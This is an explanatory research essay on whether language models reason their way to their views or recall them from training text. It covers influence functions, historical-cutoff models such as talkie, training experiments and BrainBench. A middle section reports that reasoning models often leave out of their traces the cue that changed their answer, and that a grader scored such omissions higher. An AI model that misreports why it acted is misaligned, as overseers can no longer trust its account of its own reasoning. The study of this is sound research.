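The documents that influenced the mathematical answers often demonstrated the same kind of calculation with different numbers. For all 20 questions about the slope of a line, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that gave the method in formulas or code. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned procedures from text and applied them to new numbers, rather than retrieving answers.

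Their sample contained only a small part of the pretraining text, so it may have left out rare documents that contained the answers. They thought this unlikely, partly because the sample contained steps of the answers to 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and the documents with those steps had little influence. The questions were also very easy by current standards, and the study ignored post-training. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to post-training examples. Difficult mathematics problems and easy coding problems helped most with reasoning across the two subjects.

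Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions in November 2026. They trained pairs of small models, one on a full body of text and the other on the same text without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then took test items that only the first model got right, so the removed sentences had probably made the difference. If influence functions worked perfectly, they would rank these sentences above all the others.

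For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the removed set. For facts, the best result was 35%, and only 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia. In one analysis of the Wikipedia model, two-thirds of the highest-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things a fact connects, such as Paris but not France.

These results make the earlier study's figures harder to interpret. If the method often misses the documents that taught a model a fact, it may also miss documents that contain the answer to a reasoning problem. But such misses wouldn't easily explain why Ruis and colleagues found answers so much more often for factual questions, since they used the same method for both. The models in the 2026 test were also much smaller than those in the earlier study, and the researchers trained each version only once.

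*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) applies influence methods to a subject that involves values. The researchers studied 125 Wikipedia edits by volunteers who add material about animal welfare; Gnauck belongs to the volunteers' group. They trained a small Llama model further on 118 of the edited passages and 118 unrelated ones, and did this five times with the passages in a different order. For questions about companies and animal welfare, all ten of the most influential passages came from the volunteers in every run. For other questions about the same companies, about half did, as chance would predict.

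This is good evidence that the method can pick out text on the right topic, but much weaker evidence that the edits changed the model's opinions. Any passage about animal welfare should help a model predict text on that subject, whichever side its author takes. The comparison passages included no animal welfare text by other writers, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted text, not which views it expressed.

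### Opinions spread over many documents

Both kinds of tracing work best when an answer depends on a few identifiable documents. A widely held opinion may come from thousands of paraphrases, none of which matters much on its own.

Suppose 10,000 documents in a model's training text argue for one box and 5,000 argue for two. As a crude simplification, suppose too that the model answers "one box" with a probability equal to that side's share of the documents, 66.7%. Removing one of the 10,000 would lower the probability by only about 0.002 percentage points, but removing all of them would lower it to zero. An exact search would miss most of these documents because their wording differs from the answer's, and an influence function would give each of them a score close to zero.

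Adding up the scores doesn't solve the problem. In this example, the 10,000 separate effects total about 22 percentage points, a third of the true effect. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that addition ignores overlap between documents. When one document is removed, similar ones largely make up for it, so the sum underestimates the effect of removing them all. Their formula includes a term for how each pair of documents interacts. It predicted the effect of removing groups of documents better than the standard method in all six of their tests, though these used models much smaller and simpler than a chatbot.

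Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured the effect of overlap by training 1,000 versions of a small language model, each on a random half of 1,500 questions and answers. Some answers were unique, while others had four near copies that differed by a single token. Training on an answer improved the model's prediction of it only about a third as much when the answer had near copies as when it was unique. Yet the model reproduced the answers with near copies more closely, scoring five times higher on a measure of similarity to the original. So a text can have little influence of its own even though the model has learned its content well. True paraphrases differ much more than these near copies, so the effect may be larger or smaller for opinions.

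Researchers can instead compare a whole body of text with a model's answers. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this for eight policy issues in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, using Olmo 3 and two other models with published training text. They used a classifier to label sampled documents as supporting or opposing each policy, then subtracted the number opposed from the number in favour and divided by the total. To measure the models' own positions, they collected 2,160 answers to each of 239 statements from European voting guides, varying the wording.

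The positions in the text and in the models' answers correlated at 0.88 on average. Olmo 3 leaned the same way before and after post-training, which suggests that its positions came at least partly from pretraining. But the comparison covered only eight issues, and a correlation can't show that the text caused the answers. The pretraining datasets also correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model's answers would probably match another model's pretraining text about as well as its own.

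A similar count for Newcomb's problem would still be useful, because a model's answer is stronger evidence if it goes against the view that dominates its training text. Researchers could do this for Olmo 3, whose training text is public, but outsiders can't do it for Claude Fable 5.

### Does a model's written working give the real cause?

Users of the leading commercial models usually see only a summary of a model's reasoning trace, though the trace may look like the best evidence of how the model reached an answer when its training text is private. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have a policy against releasing raw traces, according to Quanta Magazine.

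Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether a known influence on a model's answer appears in its trace. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". When the cue made a model switch to D, they used another model to judge whether the trace contained a statement that the professor's opinion had affected the choice. Merely repeating the cue didn't count. The table shows how often the traces of three early reasoning models passed this test, alongside the best result from any model without reasoning training.

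| Cue | Qwen (QwQ-32B-Preview) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer presented as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The true disclosure rates may be slightly higher, because models changed between 1% and 5% of their answers for unrelated reasons, such as randomness, and the cue may not have caused every switch. Even so, a trace that doesn't mention deference is weak evidence that the model reasoned independently. A reader might think there is a 50% chance that a model deferred to an expert named in the prompt. If traces mention deference 59% of the time when the model deferred, and never when it didn't, a trace without such a mention should lower the reader's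 estimate only to 29%. At the 13% rate of the best non-reasoning model, it should lower the estimate only to about 47%.

Post-training may contribute to models' failure to mention the cue's influence. Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to score responses, as a stand-in for the systems that developers use to reward models in training. It gave higher scores to responses that left out the cue's influence. A reasoning trace that openly defers to a professor may look confused or unhelpful to whoever is ranking it.

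All the causes in Chua and Evans's experiment were in the prompt, where the model could refer to them. If a model favours one box because it was pretrained on thousands of forum posts, the prompt contains no sign of this. A model that mentioned every cue in the experiment might still be unable to identify such a cause.

*Did the Model Use That? (2026)* describes a way to train models to report which information they relied on. The researchers check each report by removing one piece of information at a time and generating four new answers without it. This measures whether the answer depended on that piece, but it can't detect information that reinforced an answer the model would have given anyway. If a model already favours one box and then reads a good argument for it, removing the argument may not change its answer, even if the model's trace follows the argument closely.

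Some evidence also suggests that the content of a trace can matter surprisingly little. In 2025, the laboratory of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, replaced a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones. Quanta Magazine reports that the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Even when the researchers trained a model only on correct traces, it sometimes reached the right solution through invalid steps. Another group found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable trace. A third found that 30% to 60% of the steps in some models' traces had very little effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

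Kambhampati thinks a trace works like mumbling to jog one's memory, adding text that makes a useful continuation more likely whether or not that text describes a valid argument. On this view, models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects this kind of scepticism and says the model behind the company's 2026 mathematical result reasoned as a person would. The result shows that models can produce new and correct arguments, but not that every step in a trace contributes to the answer. Findings from small models on formal tasks may not apply to the newest systems.

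This limits what the decision theory results can show. Extra effort made the answers of Anthropic's models more evidential, but the argument in the trace wasn't necessarily the cause. Claude Mythos 5 worked out what functional decision theory recommended and then gave that answer. It may have followed the theory, or it may have already favoured the answer and then found a theory to support it.

Editing the trace could help separate these possibilities. If a model's trace uses a predictor that is right 99% of the time, a researcher could change the figure to 50%, correct the calculations that follow, and let the model finish. A model that relies on the calculation should switch to two boxes. Researchers can also compare a trace with the training text. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) presents a method for scoring how far each token follows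 patterns common in pretraining. The method separately considers the words just before the token, the rest of the model's output, and the question. This could show where in an argument a model falls back on familiar phrases.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research studies a network's internal activity, so it doesn't depend on the model's own account of how it reached an answer. In 2025, Anthropic used this approach to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model might answer "Austin" because it had often seen the two cities mentioned together, or it might first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital.

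The researchers found internal activity that represented Texas and contributed to the answer. When they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence of a two-step inference, because changing the intermediate step changed the answer to match. They also found a more direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined an inference with a learned association.

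Other work looks for a general difference between reasoning and recall. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) argues that one pattern in a model's internal activity controls the balance between reasoning and memorisation. A reliable signal of this kind could help identify recalled opinions, but the paper defines memorisation as a failure to generalise to new problems, and a recalled opinion can generalise well. For example, a model that has learned "always take one box" can apply it to new versions of Newcomb's problem without working through them.

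The Dallas question is a convenient test because it has an agreed answer and an obvious intermediate step. Newcomb's problem has neither, so researchers would have to decide what each explanation predicts. For instance, if a model uses the evidential calculation, its internal activity should represent the predictor's accuracy, and changing that representation from 99% to 50% should make it switch from taking one box to taking both. If it only retrieves the usual answer to a familiar problem, the same change should have little effect.

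Finding the evidential calculation inside a model wouldn't show that the calculation produced the answer. Claude Fable 5 can apply both causal and evidential decision theory almost perfectly, so it might work out what each recommends and then choose for some other reason. Researchers would have to alter each calculation separately and see which change affected the answer.

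## Experiments that change what a model is trained on

Researchers who train a model themselves can test what a text contributed by leaving it out of the training data, instead of estimating its contribution with influence functions. If a model was never trained on an opinion and still reaches it, recall can't explain the answer. Researchers can also add text or reward certain answers, then measure how much the model's opinions change.

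Even if a model couldn't have recalled an answer from its training data, it may not have reasoned its way to it. A model that guesses between one box and two in Newcomb's problem will match any given opinion half the time, and the wording of a question can hint at the answer. The test is most convincing when the right answer is hard to guess, as with the equations of a physical theory. For a question with two answers, researchers would also need to check that the model's choice changes with the premises.

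### Models that have read only old text

The simplest way to keep an idea from a model is to train it only on text written before anyone had the idea. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, the largest such model they knew of in April 2026. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English written before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, so the training text shouldn't contain any arguments about it. It may contain related ones, though, because theologians had long argued over whether people have a reason to live well if God has already decided whom to save and a good life is only a sign of having been chosen.

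The team also built a "modern twin" from recent web text. According to talkie-lm, the project's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the twin has the same architecture as talkie and used the same amount of computation, so that researchers can make controlled comparisons. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but about half the gap disappeared when the team dropped questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

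Talkie and its twin differ in more than the date of their text. Software had to transcribe every old page from a scan, and in the team's tests a model trained on raw transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Old text also covers different subjects. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff. If talkie and its twin disagreed about Newcomb's problem, the arguments missing from talkie's text would be only one possible reason.

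Levine and colleagues tested inference with computer programming, since digital computers didn't exist in 1930. They showed historical models a few Python functions and gave them 100 tries at each problem in a standard test. The models did far worse than modern ones but slowly improved with size. Every correct solution was either one simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

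Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The model can't have memorized the solution, but one of its 100 tries could have succeeded by chance. If a model copies the example and happens to make the right one-character change in 2% of tries, it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. The success rate per try would be more informative.

### Later knowledge that leaks in

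A historical model rules out recall only if its training data contains no text from after its cutoff date. An earlier 7-billion-weight version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws. The 13-billion-weight version could give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, adds that the model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly.

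These leaks are easy to miss. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie answered no when asked whether a second world war was coming, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Anyone who had asked only that question would have concluded that the filtering worked.

Leaks come from wrong dates in library catalogues and from modern prefaces and footnotes in old books. Kocur (2026) searched for them thoroughly in *Wieszcz-XIX*, while building small models from Polish text of 1800 to 1918. One check of almost 4,000 documents found 13 scans from collections that hold modern editions, and checking the catalogue dates had caught none of them. After filtering, text that was certainly too recent still made up 0.04% of the corpus. The same share of talkie's training text would be about 100 million tokens, or roughly a thousand books, and one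 book is enough to explain Newcomb's problem.

Post-training can bring in modern opinions as well. The team first trained talkie to converse using old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score its answers, and finished by training it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, the earlier version wrote in the style of modern list articles. Claude models have tended to favour one box, so if the chat version of talkie took one box, it might have learned this from them. The base model would be safer to test because it had no such training.

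Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to avoid this problem with TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cutoff, 7.24 billion weights and a training corpus of 54 billion tokens. In post-training, they accepted a response only if all its words came from a passage written before 1913 or from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A modern model wrote some of the questions, but this rule kept modern words out of the answers. They then tested the model on descriptions of 2,344 historical events. TypewriterLM predicted the text less well when the events came after its cutoff, while a modern Llama model predicted it about equally well for every period. This shows that the cutoff had an effect overall, but not that every later idea was missing.

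### Hassabis's test

In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a much harder test. Researchers would train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis meant this as a test of general intelligence, but it could also show whether a model can reason its way to a view that experts don't hold. No expert held the theory in 1911, so a model that reached it would have gone beyond its training text, and physicists could check the result.

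Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made an early attempt with a model called GPT-1900. 张 reports that Hla described physical observations to the model, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Wave theories of light couldn't explain how this happens. Einstein explained it by proposing that light comes in separate packets of energy. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea, but it didn't develop the suggestion. Most of its answers failed, often imitating the style of old physics texts without a grasp of how the phenomena were related.

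A success would also have needed careful interpretation. Hla gave the model Einstein's elevator thought experiment, in which someone in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. Einstein had this idea years after 1900 and built general relativity on it, so the prompt supplied one of the hardest steps. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 was trained on some text from after 1900, so Hla also built a stricter version. Its last training stage used reinforcement learning aimed at discovery. If that stage rewarded answers for resembling the known theories, the rewards would have given the model information about those theories.

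The historical models are also very weak. The table shows the scores Luo and colleagues report for them on two sets of multiple-choice school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Cutoff | Weights | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
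| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on harder school science, so it was never likely to discover general relativity, and its failure is little evidence of what the strongest models could do with the same text. TypewriterLM's makers tested its language skills and its cutoff, not whether it could make discoveries. Ranke-4B is a family of 4-billion-weight models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, which economic historians trained on 80 billion tokens. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, presents such models as a way of giving the past a voice. They have no known discoveries either, but their range of cutoffs suits another kind of test. If an answer first appears in a model whose training text reaches the year people published it, the model probably read it there, but if it appears in a model with a cutoff some years earlier, the model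 more likely inferred it.

*GPT-1905* allows a similar comparison in physics. It has the same number of weights as GPT-1900, but its training text runs until just before Einstein published special relativity and includes Max Planck's early work on quantum theory. If GPT-1905 proposed packets of light and GPT-1900 did not, researchers could search those five years of publications for the steps missing from GPT-1900's training text.

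Some researchers think that no language model, however capable, would pass Hassabis's test. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that a modern model could plausibly derive the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's starting assumptions, but couldn't come up with the assumptions. Einstein had very little data to generalise from, and no one can deduce a theory's starting assumptions, because deduction has to begin with them. Zahavy thinks a model would need a simulated physical world to supply the missing intuition. A result from Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, offers some support. His team gave a specialised model simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws, and the model produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each planetary system.

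But that model was built for orbits, and general-purpose models have done better in mathematics. 张 reports that in May 2026 AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this true conceptual progress because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, though it combined them with ideas already in the literature. Zahavy's argument depends on small new abstractions being different in kind from Einstein's large ones, which no experiment has shown.

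Running Hassabis's test properly would require a much stronger historical model. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original 2022 ChatGPT. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text than their 1930 cutoff. If a model at that level failed the test, the result would again be hard to interpret, because the model might lack general ability rather than a special capacity for discovery.

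### Telling a modern model to forget

Telling a strong modern model to ignore everything after 1911 would take much less computing. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested instructions like this on three models in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* The hardest questions were those whose answers depended on a later event that the question didn't ask about directly. For instance, a model told to answer as if it were 2019 might be asked which companies will do well the next year, and pick a maker of video-calling software because of a pandemic it shouldn't know about.

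The table shows how often each model's answers to such questions fitted the cutoff. In the last column, the model first restated its cutoff and then recalled relevant facts with their dates.

| Model | Instruction only | With "Let's think step by step" | With recall of cutoff and dated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

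Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o much worse. Asai and colleagues suggest that it makes a model bring up facts from after the cutoff, which then affect the answer. Even the best prompts failed about 30% to 40% of the time. A newer, stronger model might follow the instruction better. But a scientific theory affects how people write about a whole subject, so ignoring one would require a model to suppress far more than a single event.

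The instruction for Claude Fable to ignore the consensus among philosophers has the same weakness. Fable could stop reporting their majority view, but only a change in training can remove what it had learned from their arguments.

### Adding text that never states the belief

Researchers can leave text out of the training data to test whether a model's opinion depends on it, or add text to test whether it is enough to change the opinion. Adding text takes much less computation because researchers can start from a model that is already trained.

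In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (October 2026) ran such an experiment on ten models of 1.7 to 70 billion weights. They took six beliefs about oneself from a theory used in cognitive therapy: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the positive opposites of these. For each belief, they trained a copy of the model on a few hundred short reactions that someone with that belief might have to everyday events, such as a late bus. The events were the same for all six beliefs, and at most 1.2% of the reactions contained a word that named the belief.

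The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians, with 96 situations and six possible replies to each, one for each belief. A model's choice was the reply it assigned the highest probability, adjusted for length. Some questions were about immediate reactions, as the training examples were. Others covered things the training examples didn't, such as rules for living, ways of coping, and explanations of why something had happened.

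On kinds of question the models hadn't been trained on, choosing at random would pick a given belief 16.7% of the time. After training, the models chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, a rise of 14 to 24 percentage points, and all ten models shifted. Training on emotionally neutral replies didn't have this effect, and a general turn towards gloom or cheerfulness explained only part of it. When the researchers trained a model on only the half of the reactions where the belief was harder to guess, the effect spread to other kinds of question in about the same proportion.

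The size of the shift also depended on whose reactions the sentences were presented as. In one Llama model, the shift was 22 points when the sentences appeared as the model's own replies, 16.5 when they appeared as the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2, about half as much as for the model's own replies, when they appeared as examples on a therapy worksheet.

Some effects appeared in tasks unrelated to the questionnaire. When asked factual questions they could answer, models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable replied "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often as models trained on the reactions of someone who feels capable. Training that shapes a model's personality can therefore change its answers to factual questions without giving it any new evidence.

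The study suggests that a model's dissenting answer might come from training text that never states it. Searching the training examples for the sentence "I am incapable" would turn up almost nothing, though the examples produced that belief. Similarly, a model might learn to take one box from text that never mentions Newcomb's problem but consistently judges choices by the results that tend to accompany them. It is unclear whether to call this recall or inference, since the answer is new but the leaning behind it came from the text. The comparison has limits, because a belief about oneself differs from a view in decision theory, and the trained belief accounted for a minority of choices.

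Pretraining can have similar effects. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an experiment in which Tice and colleagues added documents about AI systems to the pretraining text. The resulting model behaved better on a range of measures when the documents described AIs as well behaved, and worse when they described AIs as badly behaved. The difference survived post-training, the stages in which developers turn a model into an assistant, so a leaning on Newcomb's problem that came from forum posts could survive them too.

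### Rewarding a choice without arguing for it

A model's opinions can also change when researchers add no text at all. In 2026, a group of researchers tested this on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They had it play the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of itself, with these points for the model:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 1 | −1 |
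| Model defects | 2 | 0 |

Defecting earns one more point whatever the copy does, so causal decision theory recommends it. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because a copy will probably make the same choice, and 1 is better than 0.

The researchers used 32 versions of the game. For each one, the model wrote 16 answers at a time, and each answer's grade was the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. Training then made answers with above-average grades more likely and the rest less likely. If 12 of the 16 answers cooperate, a cooperating answer meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, and earns (11 − 4) ÷ 15 = 0.47 points on average. A defecting answer meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, and earns 24 ÷ 15 = 1.6. The average grade is 0.75, so training strengthens defection until every answer defects and earns nothing, though each would have earned a point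 if all had cooperated.

The training affected the model's abstract philosophical opinions as well as its play in the game. After 70 rounds, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory when asked directly which decision theory is correct. On the 130 attitude questions of DTBench, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. On balance, about a third of the answers that had been purely evidential became purely causal.

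However, the change depended on how the question was worded. Before training, the model never agreed that cooperating with a twin is irrational, but afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 runs. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that game, it answered no in all 20 runs both before and after training. Mentioning the forum seems to have made the model recall the arguments for cooperation, and in its reasoning traces it often reasoned its way to agreeing with them. This fits context-directed extrapolation, since both sets of arguments were still available and the prompt affected which set the model used.

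The experiment provides no evidence that causal decision theory is right, because the grading method favoured it. The researchers scored each answer against a fixed set of other answers, just as causal decision theory treats the copy's choice as fixed. If they had paired every answer with an exact duplicate of itself, cooperation would have earned 1 and defection 0, and training would have pushed the model towards cooperation. One reader of the results thought that even functional decision theory should probably recommend defecting under this grading. If so, the model may have moved towards causal decision theory partly because texts so often associate that theory with defection.

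The researchers chose an artificial setting to produce the effect with few resources, and they caution that it may be much weaker in commercial training. Still, a company could unintentionally change its model's view of Newcomb's problem by training it to work or compete with other agents, and a search of the training text would not reveal the change.

### Training matched models with and without one community's writing

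None of these experiments shows why today's models favour one box. The most direct way to find out would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes LessWrong. No published experiment seems to have done this for a question on which experts disagree. Tice and colleagues came close, but they changed the training text about AI systems, not text about a scholarly dispute. Ceron and colleagues compared political views in training text with models' answers without removing any text, and Sindlinger and colleagues removed facts and grammatical patterns rather than opinions.

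Researchers could start from a public corpus, such as the one used to train the Olmo models. They would remove the forum's posts, copies of them on other sites, and pages that paraphrase their arguments, then replace this text with an equal amount of other writing of similar difficulty. Difficulty matters because the forum also contains careful explanations of probability and decision theory, and a model trained without them might simply be worse at the subject.

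They would also need to filter the post-training data, because it can contain opinions too. Ceron and colleagues found only 1.7 to 2.7 times as much text with a political leaning in pretraining data as in post-training data. No model that has read the forum should write or score the post-training examples, since it could reintroduce the view that was filtered out. Researchers would also have to repeat each training run from several random starting points. Suppose that runs with the same text vary by about 4 percentage points in how often they take one box. With three runs of each kind, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of about 3.3 points, so a gap of 5 points could easily be chance.

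The cost depends mainly on size. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token. The costs in the table are based on rough assumptions that each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour.

| Size of model | Chip-hours per run | Cost per run | Cost of six runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights, 60 billion tokens | 750 | $1,900 | $11,000 |
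| 13 billion weights, 260 billion tokens (talkie's size) | 14,000 | $35,000 | $210,000 |
| 32 billion weights, 6 trillion tokens | 800,000 | $2 million | $12 million |

Very small models cost little to train. Kocur trained three Polish ones, the largest with 349 million weights, for about $104, and other researchers have trained a small model only on neuroscience. But testing whether following the evidential calculation leads a model to take one box requires a model that can follow it. The researchers should therefore first check that both models pass DTBench's capability questions, and models of the two cheaper sizes would probably fail. The experiment would then cost too much for most university groups, though a large AI company could easily afford it.

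The possible results would mean different things:

| With the forum | Without the forum | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | The view doesn't depend on the forum, and comes from other text, post-training or inference |
| One box | Two boxes | The model needs the forum's writing to reach the view |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | The forum isn't enough, and something else makes commercial models take one box |
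| Two boxes | One box | The replacement text favours one box, or the forum's writing has an unexpected effect |

If both models took one box, the next step would be to remove the academic papers on Newcomb's problem as well. A model trained on neither side's arguments might still take one box when the predictor was 99% accurate and switch to two boxes when it was right only half the time. That would be very hard to explain by recall. The model could still have a general leaning of the kind Wu and colleagues produced, but it would have had to work out for itself how to apply it.

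Training matched pairs of several sizes would also help explain why more capable models are more inclined to take one box. If the gap between the two versions grew with model size, more capable models would be relying more on the forum. If the gap shrank while both versions moved towards taking one box, better reasoning would be a more plausible cause.

Suppose instead that only the model trained with the forum took one box. Good arguments might have changed its answer, or it might just have absorbed a common opinion, like the guru's followers. Researchers could test which happened by training one model on the best arguments for a conclusion and another on the same number of bad arguments for it. If both models shifted equally toward the conclusion, they would only be repeating opinions from their training text. Researchers could try this first on capability questions, where specialists already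 know which arguments are bad, using a finished model and a few million tokens of extra text.

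## Predictions and diagnoses checked against what happened

When a model and an expert disagree about how an experiment will turn out or what is wrong with a patient, the outcome can show who was right without anyone knowing how the model reached its answer. A model that is right in most of these disagreements deserves some trust on similar questions, even if nobody can explain its success.

The test works only if the result is missing from the model's training text, because otherwise the model could recall it. Researchers also need to look at the cases where the model and the experts disagree. An overall score includes the easy questions that everyone agrees on, and a reader doesn't need help with those.

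### Predicting the results of neuroscience experiments

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built a test called BrainBench from 200 abstracts, the summaries that open research papers, published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists on the team wrote a second version of each abstract with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by changing "increases" to "decreases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. The task is to pick the real abstract from each pair.

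The team recruited 202 neuroscientists and excluded 31 who failed attention checks, never rated their confidence or expertise, or admitted cheating. The remaining 171 had an average of ten years' research experience, though 69 were students. They made 1,011 choices and got 63.4% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Answers from people who rated their own expertise on the topic most highly were right 66.2% of the time. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4%, and each beat the experts' average. Models with 7 billion weights did about as well as much larger ones.

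The models didn't answer in words. The researchers measured how surprising each version was to a model, and counted the less surprising one as its choice. Their measure was perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*t*) × Σ log *p*)

Here *t* is the number of tokens in the abstract, and *p* is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

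A model could do well on this test just because the altered sentences read awkwardly. The researchers checked by giving the models only those sentences, without the background and methods. Accuracy fell sharply, so the models must have relied mostly on how well the result fitted the rest of the abstract.

### Who is right when the two sides disagree

BrainBench offers only two options, so when a model and an expert disagree, exactly one of them is right. Their average scores give a rough idea of which is more likely to be right. The table below is calculated from those averages, not reported in the study, and assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the expert's.

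| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 0.516 | 0.298 |
| Model wrong | 0.118 | 0.068 |

A typical model and a typical expert disagree on about 42% of pairs (0.298 + 0.118), and the model is right in about 72% of those cases (0.298 ÷ 0.416). Someone who knew only that the two had disagreed should side with the model, at odds of about 2.5 to 1.

The assumption of unrelated errors seems roughly fair. Luo and colleagues ranked the 200 pairs by how hard they were for the experts and for each model, and the experts' ranking correlated with the models' at only 0.15 on average. If the errors themselves correlated at 0.15, the model would be right in about 75% of disagreements. The figure rises because shared errors remove equal numbers of cases where only the model is right and cases where only the experts are right, and the second group is smaller to begin with. The researchers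 have released the participants' individual answers, so anyone could count how often the model was right in disagreements instead of estimating it.

However, the 63.4% is the accuracy of experts answering alone, and a majority is usually more accurate than its members. If five experts each had a 63.4% chance of being right and made unrelated errors, their majority would be right 74% of the time, and the model would be right in about 61% of its disagreements with that majority. Eleven such experts would be right about 82% of the time, slightly more often than the average model. Real experts find some of the same pairs difficult, so a real majority would gain less. BrainBench shows that models can beat the average expert, but not how they would do against a consensus.

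The fifteen models' rankings of difficulty correlated with one another at 0.75. If their errors correlated as strongly, the fifteen would be equivalent to only about 1.3 independent models, by the formula for correlated opinions. In that case, if all fifteen disagreed with a neuroscientist, their combined opinion would be worth little more than that of one good adviser.

### Checking whether the models had read the results

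The abstracts were already public when the researchers ran the test, so a model might have read some of them. Luo and colleagues looked for signs of this with the zlib–perplexity ratio:

ratio = zlib(*X*) ÷ perplexity(*X*)

Zlib is a standard program for compressing files, and zlib(*X*) measures how much information is left in a passage after compression. This measure doesn't depend on any model's training, so it is a neutral gauge of how predictable the passage is. If a passage is hard to compress but the model predicts it easily, it was probably in the model's training data. Perplexity alone would be misleading, because repetitive text such as "ha ha ha ha" also has low perplexity. That text compresses to almost nothing, which keeps its ratio low.

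Suppose, with invented figures, that two speeches each score 800 on the zlib measure. One is new to the model and has a perplexity of 10, so its ratio is 80. The model has memorised the other, which has a perplexity of 1.6, so its ratio is 500. The researchers compared the BrainBench abstracts with Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, which appears in many places online. The speech's ratio showed signs of memorisation, but the abstracts' ratios did not.

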